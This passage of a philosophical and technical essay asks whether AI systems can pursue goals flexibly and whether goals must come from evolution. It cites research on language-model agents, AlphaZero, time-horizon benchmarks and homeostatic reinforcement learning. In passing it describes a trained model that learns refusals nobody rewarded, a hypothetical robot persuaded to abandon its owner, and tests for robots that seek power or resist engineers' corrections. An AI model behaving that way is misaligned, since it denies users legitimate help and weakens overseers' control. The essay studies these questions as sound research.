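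They also tried this on a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B, with half the answers coming from a character called Alice and half from one called Bob. The same questions appeared under both labels. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused to answer under label B, while Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B.

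Nobody had rewarded the model for refusing questions with label B. The refusals spread because they were part of the policy that did well under label A. The knowledge was still there, since training under label B brought out Bob, who answered the same questions correctly. Barzdukas and colleagues built this case deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces such clear-cut characters. But the case shows that behaviour outside training can come from something the reward never tested, much as with the human taste for sugar. Researchers have to test a particular model itself to find out which motives it has.

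### From board games to long tasks

AlphaZero is the clearest historical case of competence without human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in 2018 in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. They gave the program the rules of each game but no games played by people. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to look ahead along promising lines, and usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search preferred and the actual result of the game. The improved network guides later searches better, which gives it better moves to learn from.

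In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, it won 155 games and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish in games starting from the openings most popular with human players.

Like other strong chess programs, AlphaZero pursues its goal flexibly within its games, and engineers built it without evolving a population of programs. This counts against the claim that only evolution can produce flexible goal pursuit, unless "flexible" means flexible across many kinds of problem. AlphaZero is little evidence against that version of the claim, because it had to train separately for each game, using exact rules that let it play millions of times and determine with certainty who had won.

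Language-model agents work on a much wider range of problems. After training the models on text, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task these agents can manage. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, usually by timing them, then runs the agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

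OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are indirect evidence of flexibility because the typical long task, as METR counts them, is like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault. An agent that stuck to its first plan would fail. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Training may have prepared an agent for many of the steps, but it is hard to see how it could have prepared the agent for each particular sequence of faults.

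The horizons have grown quickly, and METR has had difficulty measuring them with its existing tasks. In early 2026, it estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to have a horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need to complete them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of statistical model had also begun to affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

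Equal proportional increases in task length do not represent equal increases in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

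In November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of abilities useful in AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

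Agents succeed less often in everyday research work than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The company was judging its own products, and the results depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

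In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks are badly misleading. He uses company data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's figure at the same success rate was 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and a specialist might take a tenth as long. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

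His criticism matters for forecasting when AI will take over research, but it matters less for whether engineers have found another route to flexible goal pursuit. An agent that completes only a third of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks is unreliable, but it is still pursuing goals flexibly, because it has to change its approach many times to complete any of them.

### Borrowing from evolved minds

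Language models learned from text that people wrote, so perhaps evolution did the difficult part and engineers copied the results. In an October 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that AI developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals because they train their systems to imitate people instead of evolving them.

Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that animal minds and language models developed under different pressures. Animals have to keep their bodies alive in a dangerous world, and natural selection gave them fear, anger, curiosity and strong drives for status and reproduction. Developers train a language model first to imitate human text and then to collect rewards on particular tasks, and they increasingly choose between versions by how well users like them. An animal may die if it fails at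 any one of many tasks, which favours general ability. Karpathy thinks models' abilities are so uneven partly because they face no such consequence when they fail, even at something as simple as counting the letters in a word.

On Karpathy's view, an intelligent machine needs something to do the job that evolution did for animals, but it need not be evolution. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reposted, he calls training on text "our crappy evolution". Evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's brain, while an untrained network has only random weights. Training on text gives the network a starting point, after which it can learn from rewards.

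People also borrow their methods from others. No individual could work out from scratch how to find a seal in the Arctic, kill it and prepare the meat safely. Hunters learn these things from their elders, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued, and nobody thinks this makes their pursuit of seals less flexible. Similarly, if an agent learned to repair software from other people's code, we can't infer from this whether it can change its methods when they fail.

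Engineers have made language models broadly flexible without breeding machines, but they relied on a large body of text written by humans, whose minds evolved. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it could only play board games. No system has yet combined the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's independence from human examples, so doing this might require something like evolution.

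### Predicting text and having a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that language models do not have one. When Patel suggested that their goal is to predict the next word, Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting words does not change the world. A model trained on text learns what a person would say in a given situation, but in Sutton's view, nothing in that training makes one reply right and another wrong. Reinforcement learning provides this standard, because the right action is the one that brings reward.

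Sutton is right that predicting text is a poor description of what an agent pursues, but training a network to predict can produce behaviour with a different aim. To predict a strong chess player's next move in an unfamiliar position, a network has to find strong moves. If it plays those moves against an opponent, its behaviour tends towards winning. The language-model agent that fetched a key to open a locked door was also working towards an outcome outside the text, in a maze that its own moves changed.

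Developers have in any case added what Sutton asks for. Patel pointed out that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton granted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He distinguished this from learning about the physical world, where a system cannot calculate the consequences of its actions and has to discover them. Software tasks fall between the two, because an agent can reason about a program but often has to run it to find out what breaks.

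Sutton also objects that language models do not keep learning from what happens to them. Patel replied that a model working on a problem may detect that its approach is wrong and start again with another. Both can be true, since the model changes its plan within a task while its weights stay the same, and it may begin the next task without having learned from the last one. This is a serious limit on how it learns, but a person who could form no new long-term memories would have the same limit and could still look for another way out of a room if the door was locked.

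Someone in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton* also argues against Sutton that an intelligent agent's goals need not be its own, because we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. This removes a reason to think a machine needs its own goals before it can pursue anything intelligently, but leaves open whether it could have them.

### Evolution as an engineering method

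General intelligence might still need evolutionary search, even if narrower abilities do not. In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune writes that researchers can try to build general intelligence by discovering all its parts by hand and fitting them together, or they can build an algorithm that generates AI. The algorithm would search for good network designs and learning rules, and create the environments in which its programs learn. Clune takes evolution on Earth as proof that this general kind of process can work.

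POET, an experiment he published with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley in the same year, shows why it might help. The system bred obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Walkers that had first learned on other courses could cross some that were too hard for walkers trained on them directly. Training aimed directly at a goal may never find the useful early steps if they don't look like progress.

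Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth learning from. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI will need to be open-ended to surpass people in all areas. But they treat evolutionary algorithms as only one of several ways to achieve this, along with reinforcement learning.

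Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines selection with language models. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps good programs as parents for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar procedure to an agent's own code. Programs in these systems reproduce with variation, but the variation comes from models that gradient descent had already made competent at programming. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that selection is useful to engineers, but much weaker evidence that they need it. Clune wrote that either of his two approaches might reach general AI first.

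If evolutionary search proved necessary, that would support the claim that evolution is the only route, but it would not show that natural selection is necessary. AlphaEvolve's selection is artificial, as in domestication, because people write the test that determines which programs are used to produce new ones. A program can pass the test by multiplying matrices well, whether or not it does anything to preserve itself.

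## Must goals come from evolution or life to be a system's own?

A machine can pursue a goal flexibly even when the goal belongs to someone else. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Popa gives the example of a program that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and it suggests getting help even when the signs are ambiguous. But its designers chose the goal of getting users to seek help, and any goals the program sets for itself are steps towards that one. Popa thinks animals are different because survival and reproduction count as their own goals. She argues that even if artificial organisms reproduced, they would do so because it suited a research project.

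Popa mainly wants to know who is responsible when such a program fails, and she is surely right that its makers cannot shift the blame to it. But the owner of a guard dog is responsible when it bites someone, and the dog's anger is still its own. A daughter may owe her love of music entirely to her father's plans for her, and the love is still hers. To infer whose goal it is now from where it came from, we need a theory of what makes a goal a system's own. Some philosophers base ownership on a system's history, some on how well talk of goals explains what the system does, and some on whether it is alive.

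### Purposes from a history

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan explains why a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, though it does both. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and breed, and so hearts exist today. The noise didn't help. On this view, an item's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it exists. Millikan applies the same idea to states of mind, so a desire is for food if the mechanism behind it spread because it got animals to food.

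The best argument that goals must come from evolution is that evolutionary history explains mistakes. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Physics alone doesn't make this an error, since the frog's eye responds to small dark moving things and the pellet is one. But the response spread among frogs because such things were usually insects, so a frog that swallows lead has failed to get the food that made the response useful. History also explains why a mouse in a maze isn't pursuing a black hole, since falling into one never helped mice reproduce.

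Fred Dretske also relied on history, but he required learning within a single lifetime. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that pecks at things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. The bird's visual system already enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and the reward connects that state to pecking. The connection forms because the state indicates red pellets, so what the state indicates helps explain the pecking. Dretske calls such behaviour governed by thought. He does not apply the term to the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because natural selection produced that response and the plant did not learn it.

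Dretske's theory is hard to reconcile with the view that purposes must come from evolution, since it holds that natural selection alone never supplies them. It also allows that machines could have purposes of their own. Although Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning, he had conceded more in an earlier letter, which Dennett (1988) quotes in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. The letter accepts that an artifact could acquire original intentionality, meaning thoughts and aims that do not borrow their content from anyone else's, but not that it could have them when first created. Dennett objects that if learning can give meaning to a bird's inner states, selection should be able to do the same for innate ones, because it also works by trial and error.

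The standard test of these theories is a thought experiment in Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by coincidence turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson concluded that Swampman does not recognise them, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts at all. On Millikan's theory, even its heart is not for pumping and its hunger is not for food, because none of its parts has a history.

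This is hard to accept, because when Swampman is hungry he goes to the kitchen, and if the cupboard is bare he goes to the shop. In "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996), Karen Neander replies by comparing him with a cow made by lightning. If a species is a line of descent, the replica is not a cow even if it looks like one, and appearances may mislead us about thoughts in the same way. Millikan adds that she is describing what desires are in the actual world, as chemists describe water, so an imaginary creature cannot refute her. Butlin also accepts that Swampman is not an agent at first.

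These replies save the theory, but they make it less useful for finding out what a creature wants. The swampcow would still give milk, and Swampman's hunger would send him to the kitchen just as Davidson's did, whatever purpose we assign to it. History explains how purposes arose and what counts as failure, but it is a poorer guide to what motivates a creature now, as the human taste for sugar suggested.

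### Whether training is such a history

If learning can give a system goals, trained machines may already have them. Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions admit too many of these machines. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by gradient descent on pictures with correct labels. Some patterns of activity inside it came to correlate with pandas, and they lead to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions Dretske sets for the bird, but it isn't trying to bring anything about.

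AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another. A reinforcement learner's actions do change its situation. Butlin uses the example of Q-learning, the method behind a program that matched human players at Atari video games. The program keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

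*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for docking at its charger and nothing for opening the door to the charger's room. Its value estimates all start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it docks, which ends the episode, the error is 10 and the value of docking rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of opening the door rises to 2.25. The robot now favours opening the door because this leads to the charger, even though opening the door is never itself rewarded.

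Butlin proposes that a system has goals if it learned some of its behaviour through a process that responds to the consequences of its actions. On this view, a heart has a function but no goal, because it doesn't learn to beat in this way. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), he also argues that learning systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

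Under Butlin's proposal, a robot whose engineers stop its learning after training keeps its goals, because past learning still explains what it does. A planner that receives a complete model from its programmer has no goals, because it never learned. Butlin says that a network trained on recordings of a reinforcement learner also has no goals, even if it copies every action perfectly. In 2022 he said the same of language models such as GPT-3, because they had learned only to predict text. That reason does not apply to agents that developers now train by reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, where each command changes what the agent sees next.

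Popa could insist that the goal still belongs to the people who write the reward function. But training can also give a system aims that nobody chose, and those aims do not belong to anyone else. A more serious limitation is that Butlin describes a standard of success. He says he is not explaining what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act on a goal rather than from habit. A goal in his sense may be only a task target that the system reaches or misses without the result mattering to it.

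### Borrowed purposes

Philosophers who disagree about minds mostly agree that a vending machine's purpose is derived from its owners' purposes. Dennett describes an American machine that accepts quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where people use quarter-balboas that American mints struck from the same stock. The machine has not changed inside and accepts these as before, but they are now the right coins, and an American quarter counts as a fake. Whether it detects quarters or balboas depends on what its owners chose it for, and if it reached Panama by accident, there is no answer yet. Jerry Fodor and John Searle held that human purposes are not derived in this way.

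Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and must hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You cannot count on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, escape dangers you did not foresee, and compete or form alliances with other people's robots. Since you are asleep, it makes its own plans, some of which may take a century. Another robot may even persuade it to abandon you. If the robot only seems to plan because its purposes are borrowed, the same reasoning applies to people. Richard Dawkins has described animals, including people, as survival machines for their genes, so our purposes would be borrowed from genes, which cannot want anything. Dennett concludes that a derived purpose can be as real as any other.

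The obvious objection is that you intended the robot to protect you, whereas natural selection has no intentions, so our purposes can only belong to us. Dennett admits the difference but answers that selection still favours a design for one effect and not another, which gives the design a purpose without any foresight. The objection does show that "borrowed" is an odd word for what genes do, but it doesn't show that a maker's intentions prevent a creature from having purposes of its own. A woman's ambitions are her own even if her parents conceived her to run the family farm.

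Dennett also holds that nothing deeper than good interpretation settles what a system wants. Saul Kripke found this bizarre, at least for meaning, since he seemed to know directly what he meant by "plus". *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions that critics have attacked, often intemperately, the idea that we are free to adopt or refuse the stance from which a thing has beliefs and desires. We are free in the sense that anyone may refuse to say that a chess program wants to win, but refusing makes its moves much harder to predict and changes nothing in the program. However, talk of wanting works just as well for a chess program, which loses nothing by defeat, as for an animal defending its young, so success at prediction alone does not distinguish the targets of a task from what a system cares about.

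In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT literally has beliefs and desires. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), which only partly agrees with them, quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understood a question about the capital of France, and argue that such abilities are connected, so that answering questions goes with knowing, believing and wanting things. They do not rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, and they leave consciousness aside.

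Much of their case answers sceptics. They reply that calling a language model just autocomplete is like calling a van Gogh just pigment in oil. Models make bizarre mistakes, but so do children, and nobody doubts that children have minds. To the objection that models lack a body or original intentionality, they answer that either models do have the thing in question or thinking does not require it. They also accuse some sceptics of begging the question by claiming that text prediction explains everything a model does while leaving understanding off the list of things to explain. The accusation is fair, but it applies equally to an argument that starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

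*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It finds that language agents would have both beliefs and desires under a wide range of theories. These agents store beliefs and plans as English sentences and act on them, which fits theories that require an inner language of thought. Psychofunctionalists may still deny that the agents have beliefs and desires, because they look for inner workings like those of humans. A reply to critics by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne includes a point similar to the Panama example. On a view that one of them defends, an AI's environment helps to determine what its goals are.

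If all these attributions are correct, the GPT and Gemini models that ran a simulated investment fund literally wanted profit, and stopped wanting it as soon as researchers rewrote their instructions. This would show that a system can really want something and still be far from caring about it.

### Something to lose

John Haugeland complained in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that readers can follow an ordinary story only if they have lives of their own, in which things can go well or badly. The complaint has force, but it leaves open what would make a machine care.

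Enactivists, who think that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves, offer an explanation. A bacterium uses sugar to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it take in more sugar. If this stops for long, the cell falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium regardless of what observers think or what its ancestors did. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. The view's great attraction is that it bases value on how a system works now, so Swampman needs food from his first minute because he breathes and digests.

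Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency" (2005) that self-production is not enough, because a system either keeps producing itself or stops, and this doesn't explain how things could be going badly for a system that is still alive. He therefore added adaptivity, which requires the system to register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive and act to turn back, as a bacterium leaves poor water well before it starves. With Xabier Barandiaran and Marieke Rohde, he later defined an agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal or norm. Popa accepts this definition and lets designers supply the norm, whereas Di Paolo wants it to come from the system's own activity of keeping itself going.

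Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned these ideas into principles for engineers in "Enactive Artificial Intelligence" (2009). An artificial agent would have to generate its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with the world according to what it needs to remain viable. Giving a program sensors and legs does not meet either requirement. But the principles do not mention cells, so a machine could in theory satisfy them.

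In "Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry" (2024), Johannes Jaeger argues that algorithms cannot be agents at all. He gives three reasons. An organism manufactures itself and can set its own goals, while an algorithm receives its target from outside. Organisms also lack the division that engineers try to keep between software and hardware. Finally, organisms face a "large world" of ill-defined problems, while algorithms face only well-defined ones. The third reason is hard to reconcile with language-model agents, which often handle vague requests sensibly, though they do worse where success depends on judgment. The point about targets is more convincing, but it applies to algorithms and not obviously to machines. A robot's algorithm is only one part of the robot, just as a genome is only one part of an animal, and the animal may be an agent even though its genome is not.

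The life-based case is weakest when it moves from needing something to caring about it. The body regulates the water in its blood without wanting to. Animals also care about things other than their own survival. A plover, for example, approaches a predator to protect its young. If a system's own goals are only those that keep it going, a parent who dies for a child is not acting on a goal of her own, which is absurd. Di Paolo has suggested that habits can sustain themselves somewhat as bodies do, so a creature may defend a way of life as well as its metabolism. This helps explain how the parent's goal can be her own, but it also makes it less clear that a system must be alive to have its own goals, because a machine might have self-sustaining habits too.

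In "Biology, Buddhism, and AI" (2022), Thomas Doctor, Michael Levin and colleagues propose to define intelligence through care, and they explicitly allow for machines. They call the gap between how things are and how a system would have them "stress", and define care as concern to relieve it. On this definition, a system is more intelligent the further its care reaches in space and time. Their model is the bodhisattva of Buddhist tradition, who vows to work for the good of all living beings, and they hope that engineers could build something similar. The proposal is a humane ideal for design, but a poor argument that intelligence requires care, because it builds care into the definition of intelligence. Unless concern is defined more narrowly, even a thermostat would count as caring, since it closes the gap between a room's temperature and the one it is set to.

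### One robot, several verdicts

Engineers train a warehouse robot by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every hour its battery stays above 20% charge. They train a second robot to imitate the first from recordings. Lightning then creates an exact copy of the first robot, as well as Swampman, an exact copy of a human, who is hungry and looks for food. Do the three robots each have a goal of their own to stay charged, and does Swampman have a goal of his own to stay fed?

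| | Learned goals (Butlin) | Interpretation | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained robot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Imitator | No | Yes | No |
| Chance copy | No | Yes | No |
| Swampman | Not until he learns | Yes | Yes |

Others in each camp would fill in some boxes differently. Millikan could say the imitator has a function derived from its makers' intentions, and Doctor and colleagues might find some care in every row.

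The trained robot and the chance copy are identical inside, so they will behave the same way in the same circumstances. Whether only one of them has a goal depends on how we describe them. The robot's history is still useful evidence, because knowing what training rewarded helps engineers guess how the robot will behave in a new building.

Suppose someone rewires the dock so that it drains batteries. *Agency from a causal perspective* recommends this kind of test, which checks whether a system adapts when its actions have different effects. A robot that is still learning will stop docking after a few losses. A robot whose engineers have frozen its weights may keep docking until its battery is flat, unless it can plan with a model that it updates. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agents, natural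 or artificial, and an experimenter can observe what difference that ability makes. Butlin instead gives the frozen and learning robots the same status, despite their different behaviour at the faulty dock, and distinguishes the frozen robot from a perfect imitator that behaves just as it does.

An animal that runs out of energy dies, while a robot with a flat battery can be recharged and restarted. If engineers changed the robot so that it permanently lost everything it had learned when its battery died, it would have much more to lose, but with the same weights and the same reward it would behave exactly as before. Natural selection tends to remove reckless animals, but nothing comparable makes the robot careful unless its engineers penalise the loss in training. They could also train a robot that loses nothing when its battery dies to guard its battery closely. Having something to lose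 changes behaviour only when some part of the system responds to it, and experiments are needed to find out whether an internal drive of that kind would make the robot better at its work.

An experimenter could also test whether the robot seeks power outside the tasks it trained on, neglects deliveries to get it, or resists engineers who try to change its priorities. These are the signs of caring about something, and they matter a good deal to anyone who works beside the robot. A follower of Butlin and an enactivist could agree on all the results and still disagree about whether the goal was the robot's own.

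## Do learning systems perform better with built-in drives?

A warehouse robot has to keep its battery charged, whether or not staying charged is one of its own goals. Its engineers could write a rule that sends it to the dock whenever the charge falls to 20 per cent. They could reward it only for deliveries, so that it has to learn to charge in order to keep delivering. Or they could give it something like hunger, by making charging more rewarding as the battery runs down. If the robot with the hunger-like drive delivered the most parcels, and nothing else worked as well, that would be good evidence that capable machines need motives like those that evolved.

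### Hunger as a formula

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns reward. Keramati and Gutkin's *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) instead derives reward from the needs of a body. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions such as temperature and blood sugar, each of which has a set point, the value that suits the body best. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and the reward for an outcome as the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive.

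Suppose an animal has a single need, energy, with a set point of 10, and its drive is the square of the distance from that point, *D* = (10 − energy)². At an energy of 6, the drive is 16. A meal that adds 3 brings energy to 9 and the drive to 1, so the reward, which is the drop in drive, is 16 − 1 = 15. A second meal overshoots to 12, where the drive is 4, and the reward is 1 − 4 = −3. The animal learns to stop after one meal without a separate rule for satiety. If it had started at 2, the first meal's reward would have been 64 − 25 = 39, so the same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

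It might seem that such an animal should starve itself first, to get more out of its meals. It doesn't, provided that it discounts later rewards by some factor γ below 1 at each step. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on are the drives after each step, adding up the discounted rewards gives

total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The animal cannot change its initial drive *D*₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. An animal that goes straight from 6 to 10 and stays there earns 16. One that first fasts down to 4 loses 20, then gains 36 by feasting up to 10. The gain comes a step later, so it counts as only 32.4, and the total is 12.4. Without discounting, both animals would earn 16. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

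The simulated learner also acts before a need arises. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but in one experiment, laboratory animals that received a cue before each daily alcohol injection cooled less and less over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated learner learns the same response, because warming up in advance keeps it closer to its set point. It also uses taste to estimate the value of food and water, since their effects on the body come later. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which has no calories, and why thirsty animals in another experiment worked for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach.

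An engineer can write a drive as a one-line reward and leave the rest to ordinary learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes neural networks trained on such rewards, in simulated bodies and on real robots. Some simulated bodies learned to move about because food was out of reach, although movement itself was not rewarded. This is good evidence that drives work, but testing whether they work better than the alternatives requires a measure of success separate from the reward.

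### Why thirst can help an animal eat

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supply one. They call it fitness, by analogy with evolution, but an experimenter can choose any measure, such as parcels delivered. The optimal reward problem is to choose the reward function whose learner scores highest on fitness, averaged over the environments it might face. In symbols,

*r*\* = the *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)],

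where *h* is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment, *F* is the fitness of that history, and E is the average.

The obvious candidate for the best reward is fitness itself. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, which walls divided into four rooms. One corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed from one life to the next. Each meal stopped the animal's hunger for a single step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the most fitness:

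| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Animals with this reward gained more fitness than any whose reward depended only on hunger. The animals were hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most, and there thirst lowers the reward by an extra 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, animals stayed well watered but ate too little.

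In principle, an animal rewarded only for food could have learned that water was useful. But the animals used Q-learning, which passes value back only one step at a time, and a drink in the far corner comes many steps before the next meal. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward immediately. Water was useful in every life, so a search across lives could build the value of water into the reward, but each animal still had to learn where the water was.

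In a second experiment, the animals had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of each life. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded the act of opening a box. Animals with this reward practised on empty boxes, as if playing, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

### What a better planner still needs

If thirst helps only because the animal learns slowly, a cleverer animal might not need it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that extra rewards compensate for an agent's limits. They tested this by varying how many steps ahead a simulated bird could look as it hunted worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever the bird ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. If the new worm was too far away, a reward for eating gave the bird no reason to choose one direction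 over another. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same situation, which made it search more systematically. At some lookahead limits, this helped at least as much as letting the bird look two steps further. Once it could look eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm, the extra reward made no difference.

They also tested a bird that could plan any number of steps ahead but could see a worm only when it was on the same square. Rewarded only for eating, it caught almost no worms, while a bird moving at random caught 6 per 1,000 steps. The extra reward raised the planning bird's catch to about 75. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked caught about 115 without any extra reward, so better memory helped more than the reward that substituted for it.

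Another agent could not tell apart two squares in a dark room, and it kept walking in and out of the room because it wrongly predicted where it would come out. The researchers gave it a penalty for entering places where its predictions had been failing, and its catch rose from about 14 worms per 1,000 steps to about 90. To an observer, the agent might have seemed afraid of the dark. The penalty helped because it compensated for a particular flaw in how the agent represented its world, and a hunger or fear copied from a mammal would have done that only by luck.

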